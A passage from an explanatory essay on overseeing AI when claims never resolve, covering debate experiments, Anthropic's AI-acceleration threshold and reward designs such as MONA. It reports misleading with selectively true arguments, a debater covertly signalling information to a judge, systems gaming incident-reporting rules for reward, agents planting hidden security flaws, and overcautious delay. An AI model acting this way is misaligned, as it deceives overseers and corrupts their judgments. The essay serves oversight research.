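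For a causal argument, stability limits how far small doubts can add up. If the case for delay needs five assumptions and fails if any one is false, ρ is 5. If each assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the argument has up to a 25% chance of failing. An overseer should be wary of such an argument even if every step sounds convincing.

But an argument can be perfectly stable and still rest on a guess. If the case for delay depends on a single assumption, that no unrecorded influence affected both the decision and the risk, then ρ is only 1. The conclusion is still as doubtful as the assumption, and the judge must decide whether the assumption holds. Both protocols treat her opinion at this last step as an *oracle*, a source whose answers they take as correct. The theorems ensure that the verdict follows from her opinion, which is no better than a guess if she has no evidence about the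 assumption.

The protocols also treat an argument that is too sensitive as a losing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reject unstable arguments even when they are correct, because their protocol can't tell which ones are true. Buhl and colleagues describe this as returning no answer, which they consider safe but unhelpful. If the case for delay fails in this way, an overseer should not conclude that delay is harmful, because the case against it might fail too. She needs to hear both cases before recording the question as undetermined, and to look separately for stable arguments that depend on one untestable assumption.

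### What people know from experience

Some truths may have no step-by-step argument behind them. Buhl and colleagues worry that people and AI systems know some things only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. They think this is especially likely in AI research, where people may struggle to defend their sense of which projects are promising. Similarly, an engineer who has seen hundreds of releases might be good at sensing which ones needed more time without being able to explain how.

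Barnes and colleagues had this problem with a question about how a slinky, a coiled spring toy, behaves. Videos showed clearly what it did, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could find a convincing explanation. The researchers dropped such questions because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater can say only what the evidence shows, not why. A debater with a hunch about a rejected release doesn't even have a video to show, because the release never happened.

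The gap may be large for advanced AI. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that the advantage of AI systems over people may come less from computing power than from facts they have learned about the world. Most debate theory assumes the reverse. A judge can check a long calculation piece by piece more easily than a pattern learned from a million cases.

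A debater could still cite its record. If a system had correctly predicted which of 500 releases would go wrong, the judge could check that record and give some weight to the system's next unexplained prediction. The debate would then depend on whether skill at answering questions that resolved carries over to claims that never will.

### Debate compared with markets

Debate avoids some of the faults of conditional markets. It doesn't require a bet to settle, so refunds can't distort the answer. The judge can ask directly what a rule imposing a delay would do, instead of inferring it from prices that reflect the circumstances in which the developer chooses to delay.

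Debate also rewards a participant for pointing out a confounder, whereas a trader who knows about one can't profit by correcting the price. In the debate, the pro-delay side's best argument was to point out a confounder.

But traders get paid according to what happens, at least for the option that someone chooses, whereas debaters win by convincing a judge. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. An overseer who thinks that delays are obviously prudent might reward a weak argument for them, and she won't later see an outcome that shows her mistake. They suggest training judges, finding out which questions judges can't assess reliably, or taking a majority vote of several judges, though a vote is little help if all the judges share the same bias.

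Even occasional mistakes by the judge could do lasting harm to a system that learns from her verdicts. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some problems, a system that would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge can make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k* if she gets *k* verdicts wrong. In ordinary training on labelled examples, *k* wrong labels eventually add little more than *k* mistakes. The proof concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show how bad the effect would be in practice. But when claims never resolve, the developer would have no outcomes to use in finding and removing the wrong verdicts.

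A debater can also mislead without saying anything false. In Barnes and colleagues' debates, dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The anti-delay debater's opening did this with two accurate incident rates. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack a misleading framework, so Barnes and colleagues required each side to build its own case. An overseer could likewise require each debater to give its own account of what influenced the decisions and the incidents.

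A debate can do harm even when its verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a protocol in which one debater reports the probability of each step in a long calculation. The other can challenge any report, and the judge rejects a challenged report if it is wrong by more than a small tolerance. The first debater can therefore adjust its reports within that tolerance to convey something unrelated to the question, with little effect on its chance of winning.

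Each adjustment reveals very little, but Holland and colleagues show that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Halving the size of the adjustments cuts what each round reveals to about a quarter, so a debater with four times as many rounds can convey the same amount more discreetly. They propose checking for persistent deviations across several rounds, which limits this particular tactic but gives the judge more work. Their result measures how much information reaches her, not whether she notices it or changes her mind.

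Debaters who argue in ordinary language have more freedom, because they can choose which true things to mention. Suppose the pro-delay debater wins with a sound argument and accurate examples, all of which show the same team of engineers missing a fault. The judge reaches the right verdict about delay but also comes to distrust that team, although its record may be no worse than other teams'. She may then ignore the team's next warning about a release.

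## What have experiments with AI debate shown about such questions?

Experimenters have to compare judges' verdicts with known correct answers to find out whether debate makes the judges more accurate. Claims that never resolve have no known correct answers, so the usual experiments leave them out.

*Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes the standard workaround, called *sandwiching*. A judge who doesn't know the answer hears the debate, and the experimenter checks whether she reaches the same verdict as an expert who does. When the question is about a rejected option, such as delaying a release, nobody can serve as the expert, because even the developer's most experienced engineer hasn't seen what would have happened.

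In early experiments, debaters argued over reading comprehension questions and quoted from a story that the judge could not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that judges did better with two human debaters than with one adviser. A 2024 study found the same with AI debaters, but later tests that hid nothing from the judge gave weaker results.

A few researchers avoid needing an answer key by measuring something other than accuracy. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) recorded whether language models changed their positions when they discussed 50 opinion questions in committees of two or three. This measure would not show whether a committee that changed its mind about delaying releases, for example, had moved towards the truth or away from it.

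### Disputed facts that someone has already settled

Two experiments with human judges come closer to an overseer's situation, because the judges already held strong or mistaken beliefs about the subject.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people as judges for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a judge said whether a claim was true, questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser, and then answered again. In the single-adviser sessions, called *consultancy*, the adviser argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and GPT-4o played every debater and adviser.

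In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They made sure about half the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. They collected 507 human judgments across five versions of the experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser.

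| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Covid claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Covid claims, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the Covid experiment, judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The gap was 15 points for people with mainstream views and about 5 points for sceptics, though the smaller gap could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

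Much of the gap arises because a single adviser can talk a judge out of the right answer. When a judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, she ended with the right answer only 49% of the time. An overseer who asks one AI system whether a delay would have helped takes a similar risk, and she would never learn that it had misled her.

Judges' confidence was also more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, with an average squared error of 0.231 compared with 0.335. But it was only slightly more accurate than always reporting 50% confidence, which would have given an error of 0.25.

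Like an overseer's questions, these claims involve contested evidence and strong prior beliefs. But experts had already checked each claim against journal articles, and the debaters could cite sources. Rahman and colleagues also screened out claims that reliable sources could not verify. A typical claim compares how well cloth and surgical masks block aerosols, which a laboratory can measure. A claim about how many lives a mask mandate would have saved is equally controversial, but it would fail the screening.

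In the other experiment, the 16-point gain after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but more than half of it only brought the judges up to the 50% they would have scored by guessing at random. Another group watched a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval (49% to 67%) includes 50%, so they may have learned nothing that carried over. This matters to an overseer who hopes a debate about one release will help her judge the next.

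The judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy. Of those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the same sample. Combining several judges' answers by majority vote raised the accuracy of group decisions from 43% to 63%.

Results for AI judges conflict. In the Covid experiment, AI judges that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the humans. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068). The accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%.

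Panels of AI judges did badly when they were made up of copies of one model. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief and others a false one, then had them deliberate in threes. Outnumbered copies gave in 26% of the time when they were right, compared with 18% when they were wrong. Panels that had to reach a consensus became less accurate. Mixing different models reversed the pattern, but the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the models alone may not explain it.

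The facts in this experiment were unfamiliar but settled. A judge could have looked up whether supersonic aircraft had carried passengers. Carro and colleagues think that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack. In a debate about a delay that never happened, a debater can still point out a confounder or a date that the judge missed, but nobody can look up what the delay would have caused.

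### When does a critic help?

An overseer who already has the developer's full records still needs help seeing what is wrong with an argument based on them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate gives this kind of help, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI system, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a second, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Both argued their case, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem and solution judged whether the solution was correct.

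They compared this with a proposer who defended its solution unopposed. They scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, though one of those gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. For the other two pairs, adding a critic made no measurable difference.

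The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from sessions without a critic, but in 31% of those from sessions with one. An overseer could likewise stop checking the records if she treats a debate as testimony to weigh.

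A single critique gave the judge almost all the benefit of debate, and later rounds added nothing measurable. If this also holds for causal questions, an overseer could get most of that benefit by asking a second system to find the unstated assumption in the first system's argument.

But the experiment contained no causal questions, and hidden tests or a known solution settled every answer. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could expose a causal assumption in a scientific proposal or a confounder in an experiment, but say they did not test this. They also advise anyone using debate to first measure whether the critic is better than the judge on the kind of question they care about. An overseer can't do this for claims that never resolve, because she has no known answers to check either of them against.

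### Forecasts, and confidence that only rises

Forecasting questions involve uncertainty that puzzles lack. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had three AI systems forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had since resolved. The systems forecast each question separately, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised their own. Unlike in adversarial debate, the systems reviewed each other's work cooperatively, with no assigned sides to defend and no judge to persuade.

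The researchers scored the median of the three forecasts by *log loss*, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual outcome falls.

| Group | Log loss before review | Log loss after review |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same background information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
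| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant change (p = 0.017). The change is small, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for having made four comparisons. A standard correction would have required p to be below 0.0125, so the change would not have been significant.

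The lack of any gain among copies fits the results from Carro and colleagues' panels. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they can do little to correct each other. Ordinary debate also often uses the same model for both sides, but it assigns them opposing positions. Having to disagree may bring out objections that a cooperative review among copies would miss, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

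Because the questions were about what would happen rather than what an action would cause, a group could improve on all of them and still confuse conditional probabilities with causal ones.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, studied policy debates that had no correct answer. They ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy proposals, and after each speech they privately asked each debater to estimate its chance of winning. They could detect errors in these estimates without an answer key because two opponents' chances must add up to 100%.

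Debaters' estimates of their chance of winning rose from an average of 73% after their opening speeches to 83% by the end. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of at least 75%. Estimates rose to 57% by the last round even when models were told that they were debating a copy of themselves and that their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

These figures measure how confident debaters were of winning, and a debater could be confident of persuading a judge without being confident that its case was true. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result is a problem for the proposal that a debater should admit when the records leave a question open, because a system that grows more confident as its opponent raises objections is unlikely to volunteer that neither side can know the answer.

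An overseer might instead ask a system to name the assumption its answer depends on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* that models are poor at this. They had models separately forecast each of 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions many times, then looked for the *cruxes*, factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answers might have changed the conclusion. The cruxes a model named in advance matched the actual ones less often than a random reshuffling of the same list would have.

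On the Metaculus questions, the model naming cruxes had not seen the news that the forecasts drew on. In the basketball study, it had read the same scouting reports and still did badly. Reber and colleagues conclude that for important decisions there is no substitute for generating many answers and comparing them. The same may be true of debates. An overseer would learn more about what is in dispute from twenty separate debates about delay, if half turn on the engineers' judgment and half on the attackers' plans, than from one debater's statement of its own key assumption. Comparing debates requires no answer key, but it finds what the systems disagree about, so it could miss an assumption they all share.

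### A debate about a hidden trial result

A direct test would need causal questions whose answers exist but are hidden from the debaters and the judge. Randomised trials can supply such answers for average effects.

Suppose a trial has finished but its results are not yet public. With the sponsor's help, experimenters give the debaters and the judge the trial's design, the results of the untreated group, and records of patients outside the trial who chose whether to take the treatment. They withhold the results of the treated group. One debater argues that the treatment lowered the death rate, and the other argues that it did not. The judge then states a probability that it did, and the experimenters score that probability by its squared error against the hidden result.

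The records from outside the trial matter because they can mislead, as the observed incident rates do in the invented release example. Someone who knows the results but has no other role in the experiment should choose the trials so that the records point to the wrong answer in half of them. Otherwise, a judge could score well by trusting the raw rates.

The judge's score after a debate means little unless other judges answer the same questions under other conditions.

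| What the other judges receive | What the comparison with debate would show |
|---|---|
| The records alone | Whether debate helps at all |
| The records and one adviser arguing for an assigned answer | Whether an opponent protects the judge |
| The records and one independent critique | Whether the exchange of arguments adds anything |
| The debaters' own forecasts, without reasons | Whether arguments add anything to what the models already believe |
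| A debate with the treatment's name removed | Whether the verdict depends on the treatment or only on how such trials usually turn out |

The last condition adapts a method from *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026). Koyun collected 9,996 comparisons between treated and control groups from 7,207 completed trials, and had models predict the difference with and without being told what the treatment was. Claude Sonnet 5's squared error was 20% lower when it was told. A program trained on earlier trials had looked reasonably accurate, but its error was 12% higher with this information than without it. The program had learned how trials usually turn out, but nothing useful about particular drugs.

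The main practical danger is that a debater may have memorized a trial's results during training. When Koyun looked only at trials completed after one model's training data ended, 217 comparisons remained, and the benefit of knowing the treatment was 1%, with a confidence interval from −10% to 12%. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether memorization explained the model's better results elsewhere. An experimenter would need about 360 independent judgments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in judges' accuracy from 60% to 70%. Several judges could assess each trial, but a few hundred unpublished trials would still be hard to find.

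Several results would count against debate:

- Judges do no better after a debate than with the records alone or a single critique.
- They become more confident without becoming more accurate, especially when the raw rates mislead.
- The benefit appears for old trials and disappears for those the debaters can't have seen.
- Judges become less accurate as the debaters become more capable.

The last of these would be the most worrying, because it would mean that better debaters were winning by persuasion.

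For claims about a single past event, the experimenters would need a simulation they could rerun, rather than a trial. The debaters and the judge would see the record of the first run. The debaters would then argue about what the other choice would have led to, and they and the judge would learn the answer only after the verdict.

A simulation could also test whether debate creates false certainty. In the earlier example of a perfect trial, the same incident rates were compatible with a delay preventing 44% of incidents or all of them. The experimenters could simulate a world of each kind, draw half the incidents from each, and remove any sign of which world an incident came from. The best answer to "Would a delay have prevented this?" would then be 72% every time, for an average squared penalty of 0.20. A judge who was always certain that a delay would have prevented the incident would average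 0.28. If judges scored worse after debates than before them, the debaters would have persuaded them of an answer that the evidence could not support.

There appears to be no published experiment of either kind. Koyun has the hidden results but no debaters. The closest experiment that used a simulation may be *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), in which AI agents debated trades and a simulated market determined the returns. A return shows whether a trade made money, but not whether the agents were right about why or what a different trade would have earned. The researchers reviewed the reasoning in one of these debates and flagged "causal overreach" more often than any other fault.

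## Where does AI oversight already rest on claims it cannot check?

AI developers already make safety decisions that depend on unresolved claims. Anthropic has a risk threshold that depends on how much AI has sped up its research, so it must estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI. Developers can also train an AI system on an overseer's forecasts of what the system's actions would lead to, including actions it never takes.

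### A threshold that refers to a world without AI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, including a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. A model crosses the policy's threshold for this risk if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace.

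Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the threshold concerns "AI-attributable acceleration", meaning the model's own contribution to the pace of development rather than any speedup from hiring more people or buying more computing power.

The threshold therefore compares Anthropic's actual pace with the pace it would have had without AI. The second pace is an unobserved potential outcome, because Anthropic's staff use AI every day and there is no identical company working without it.

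Anthropic starts from observed results, combining hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score per model and plotting the scores of its best models against time. It then fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the second slope by the first. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models was used as the dividing point. The lines are fitted to only a few models, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the newest model precisely.

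Most of that range lies above two, but Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. It gave four reasons:

- The people behind the advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- Any help that did go into Mythos Preview came from older models, so the bend can't show what Mythos Preview itself contributes.
- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but individual productivity doesn't translate directly into research progress.
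- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

Anthropic calls the interviews with researchers its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. The researchers are also making counterfactual judgments when they say how their own work would have gone without help.

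The second reason is sound, but it means Anthropic has to decide whether a new model crosses the threshold before it can see how the model affects the pace of research.

The third depends on how strongly research progress responds to researchers' output. Anthropic gives no number for this in the card, but says that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. Suppose progress grows as a fixed power of productivity. A 40-fold gain then doubles progress if the exponent is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds progress up by 30%. Other exponents give very different answers:

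| Exponent | Pace of progress if productivity is 4 times as high | Productivity gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times as fast | 38-fold |
| 0.35 | 1.6 times as fast | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast | 4-fold |

With an exponent of 0.5, the same survey would put Anthropic exactly at its threshold.

### A steady pace can hide AI's contribution

Anthropic also uses the capability trend to rule out acceleration, reasoning that if overall progress has not sped up, then AI has not sped it up either. This follows only if progress would have continued at its old pace without AI.

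Research might instead have become harder. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 14 points a year and still do, but would now improve by only 7 without AI. The trend line stays straight even though progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes internal use of recent models as "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". If that is right, progress would have been slower without them. The card also reports no clear signs of dramatic acceleration beyond the current rate, but that finding does not show how much slower progress would have been.

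In April, Anthropic defined the threshold by the model's contribution, which the slope of a trend line doesn't measure. An overseer might reasonably care more about acceleration beyond the old pace, since AI that only offsets the growing difficulty of research is less alarming than AI that doubles the usual pace of progress.

Mythos 5.1, a later model, scored about 162 on Anthropic's index, roughly in line with other recent models and above the old trend by a similar margin. Anthropic now thinks the bend was a one-time jump with Mythos Preview that raised the whole line without making it permanently steeper. But later results won't show how big the jump would have been without AI.

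Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says the company also combines direct productivity estimates with indicators of how much staff use AI and how much of their output involves it. Anthropic read these as showing a meaningful acceleration, mostly in engineering work and less in research judgment, but not a sustained doubling. It publishes little of this evidence, for competitive reasons. In September it added that its indicators lag, so it would struggle to measure very recent acceleration.

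The other half of the threshold, whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, is easier to test. In an internal evaluation called CoBench, a model sees the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at a past date and has to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Its answer is graded against the engineers' diagnosis. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. There is no similar record for checking estimates of how fast research would go in a company without AI.

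### Who checks the estimate?

The main outside check comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR had public evidence and also received a confidential supplement, which contained an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

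METR also assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic describes the findings as consistent with its own. According to METR's statement in Anthropic's September card, the assessment relied primarily on information from Anthropic and knowledge of earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few of its own tests over ten business days.

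An outside reviewer can catch bad reasoning and test the model directly. But when the reviewer and the company rely on the same figures, their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. METR's own tests measure what the model can do on a set task, whereas the threshold concerns what happened to the company.

In July, METR (2026) also estimated, from outside the company, how much more productive AI had made Anthropic's researchers, given the growth in their code output. Under one set of assumptions, in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the estimated gain was 2.33- to 2.66-fold.

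METR warned that the extra code might be worth less than the old code. It might be wordier, or researchers might be writing it because they enjoy it. AI might also have made people more than 20 times as fast at producing code that is only 5–20% as valuable and that nobody would have bothered to write before. For example, a researcher who used to write 100 lines a day might now write those 100 plus 400 others, each worth a tenth as much. Her output is five times as large, but its value has risen by only 40%. METR noted that Anthropic's internal data could settle some of these doubts.

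Anthropic's fourfold figure is open to a similar question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what the company means by "productivity uplift". On one straightforward reading, AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour without AI. The author writes that he would expect advanced AI much sooner if he believed the figure in that sense.

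A respondent might be making a weaker claim, for example that a typical task now takes a quarter of the time. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, the difference in how long tasks take, and value, meaning whatever the respondent's team or managers would find valuable. A programmer who uses AI to make a chart in five minutes instead of two hours reports a large gain in speed, but the gain in value is small if she would otherwise have skipped the chart.

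### Developers who misjudged their own work

Even in a clearly worded survey, people have to compare the work they did with work they didn't do. METR tested how well people make that comparison in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

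| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before starting | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after finishing | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

Suppose a task would take 60 minutes without AI. Given the measured slowdown, it takes 71 minutes with AI. A developer who knows it took 71 minutes and believes AI saved 20% must think it would have taken 89 minutes without AI, which is an overestimate of almost half.

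Even after doing about 15 tasks each, some with AI and some without, the developers revised their estimate by only four points and still had the direction wrong. They never did the same task both with and without AI, so they could only compare different tasks.

The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of AI today. The misjudgment may last longer, because people with better tools still can't observe the work they would have done without them. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their gain by the same proportion, their fourfold figure would fall to about 2.7, which is still large. But nobody knows whether the same proportion applies to other people and newer tools.

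A new trial could run into a selection problem. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to take part if they might have to work without it, and those who do take part may hold back the tasks they would least like to do without it. Suppose 100 tasks would each take the same time without AI, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 25%. If developers hold back 40 of the tasks on which AI helps, a perfectly randomised trial on the remaining 60 will find a saving of about 8%. That result is right for those 60 tasks but understates the effect on the developers' work as a whole.

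### From tasks to a company

Even with every task included, such a trial measures how AI changes the time that particular people spend on particular tasks. A company's pace also depends on everything else the work requires. Anthropic points out that researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale, and faster coding doesn't provide that computing power.

Suppose coding takes 40% of a research project's time and waiting for experiments takes the rest. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the project takes 70% as long, so progress is about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would make progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

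Task times might also understate a company's gain from AI. A researcher with AI may try an idea she would otherwise have dropped, and comparing times on assigned tasks would not measure that.

Randomising larger units would capture more of these effects. Anthropic could, for example, give some teams a new model several months before others and compare what they achieve. This would measure the new model's benefit over the previous one, which is close to what the company needs to know when it assesses a release. But teams share code, ideas and computing power, so the teams without the new model would benefit from it too, and the comparison would understate its effect. It also would not measure what a company would achieve with no AI at all.

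### Rewarding an action for its expected effects

Comparisons with actions nobody took also matter when developers train AI systems. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer rewards a system for some actions and adjusts it to take them more often. The reward can depend on what happened after an action or on what an overseer expects it to lead to.

In the release example, suppose a developer trains a system to advise on releases with a serious problem, where the risk of an incident is 30% with a delay and 50% without. If the developer deducts one point per incident and follows the system's advice, the system loses an average of 0.30 points when it advises delay and 0.50 when it advises release. The system can learn from these penalties that delay is better, but only if the developer sometimes delays and sometimes releases.

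An overseer who forecasts the effects can instead score the advice immediately, including advice that the developer rejects, because she doesn't need to see an outcome. The system then learns from her beliefs about the two options. If she thinks the risk with a delay is 60% when it is actually 30%, the system will learn to recommend release.

A reward based on observed effects has its own weakness, because a system may be able to change what the developer observes. If the system also writes the rules for reporting incidents, and those rules miss half of the incidents, its average penalty after a delay falls from 0.30 to 0.15. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever earlier steps lead to fewer reported incidents later.

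Farquhar and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 to remove that incentive, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). The developer rewards each step separately, based partly on how good an overseer expects its later consequences to be, and doesn't count rewards for later steps towards earlier ones. Under MONA, the system gets no reward from the clean record that weak reporting rules produce. Its reward for the rules depends only on what the overseer thinks of them when she reads them, and she may well see that they would miss incidents.

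The drawback is that the system can't learn useful steps whose benefits the overseer doesn't foresee. For example, it might propose an unusual test that would reveal a fault three weeks later. Training on outcomes could show that the test works, but an overseer who considers it pointless will give it a low score every time.

*Hindsight simulation*, used in a method from the same year called RLHS, is meant to improve the overseer's judgment. Before she rates the system's advice, she sees a simulation of what would happen if someone followed it. An overseer might approve of a reassuring answer that a model is ready for release, then reconsider after reading a simulation in which an attacker exploits the model. Her approval then depends less on how good the advice sounds and more on its simulated consequences. But she still hasn't seen the real ones. If the simulation wrongly shows attackers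 giving up when a release is delayed, she will overrate the delay, perhaps with more confidence than before.

### Mistakes that experience leaves alone

As with the job candidate Eve, people discover mistakes about the option they took more readily than mistakes about the one they rejected. The table below shows three overseers who train a system on their own forecasts for releases with a serious problem. The developer follows the system's advice and records what happens.

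| Forecast risk with delay / without | The system's advice | Incidents the developer observes | Does the developer discover the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 10% | Release | 50% | Yes, because the overseer expected 10% |
| 60% / 50% | Release | 50% | No |
| 30% / 90% | Delay | 30% | No |

The second and third overseers were both too pessimistic about the option they rejected. The third overseer's mistake does no harm, because delay is the better choice anyway. The second overseer's mistake causes 20 extra incidents per 100 releases, yet every incident rate she sees matches her forecast, so more data will only make her more confident.

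MONA doesn't correct the second overseer's mistake, because her wrong forecast also determines the rejected option's score. Hindsight simulation could help if the simulator makes different mistakes from hers. If it realistically shows engineers repairing the fault during a delay, she may notice that 60% is too high. But a simulator that learned about delays from the same sources as she did may repeat her mistake. Training on observed outcomes avoids her forecast but gives no information about an option until someone tries it, which is why some designs include random decisions. Using debate verdicts as rewards would raise the same problem whenever the judge had to guess.

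### Comparing every action with doing nothing

An overseer who can't forecast consequences reliably might prefer an AI system to stay close to a safe default. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method that does this by comparing each possible action with a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing.

An AI agent lists some possible actions and scores how useful each would be. Several overseers, who may be weaker models, then score every action and the baseline. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's:

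penalty(*a*) = Σ_i |*q_i*(*a*) − *q_i*(*a*₀)|

Here *q_i* is the score from overseer *i*, *a* is the action and *a*₀ is the baseline. The agent takes the action with the highest value of usefulness minus λ × penalty. The number λ sets how cautious it is, and changes after every decision:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the developer will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ changes.

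For example, let α be 5% and η be 0.3, and suppose an action is 0.7 more useful than doing nothing but has a penalty of 2. The agent takes it only when λ is below 0.35. Starting from 0.5, λ falls by 0.015 after each harmless decision, so the agent does nothing for 11 rounds and then tries the action. If the action does harm, λ rises by 0.285, and the agent does nothing for the next 19 rounds before trying again. If the action always does harm, the agent does harm in one round out of 20, the 5% the developer allowed.

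This partly solves the second overseer's problem. When the agent acts cautiously and no harm follows, it becomes bolder and eventually tries an option that the overseers had steered it away from. If they were wrong to fear that option, the trial can show that it is harmless. The individual overseers don't learn from this, though, because the method changes only the weight on their combined judgment.

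Taking the absolute difference can also penalize an action for looking safer than the baseline. If an overseer scores doing nothing at 5, actions scored 1 and 9 both get a penalty of 4. This could discourage an agent from repairing a dangerous fault that would otherwise remain.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each problem, an AI agent wrote a quick, a moderate and a thorough solution. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed the solutions, with the quick one as the baseline.

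| Rule for choosing a solution | Chosen solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the quick one | 0% | 12.0% |
| Tolerate flaws in 5% of cases | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Tolerate flaws in 10% of cases | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Ignore the overseers | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed within about one percentage point of its targets under four choices of baseline. But it made the agent much less useful, and the loss doesn't account for problems left unsolved.

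The guarantee behind these results requires the baseline to do no harm. Overman and Bayati set the baseline's loss to zero by assumption instead of estimating what the baseline leads to. The assumption was accurate here because they never planted a flaw in a quick solution.

The assumption fails in the release example, where the natural baseline is to delay, because incidents follow 10.4% of delayed releases. If the developer tolerates incidents in 5% of cases, λ will tend to rise even when the system delays everything. The system will end up delaying every release and still miss the target by 5.4 points.

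The developer could treat delay as the baseline and count only the harm an action causes beyond it. A delay would then have zero loss by definition. But to calculate the loss after a release, the developer would need to know whether the same incident would have happened after a delay, and that claim is unresolved.

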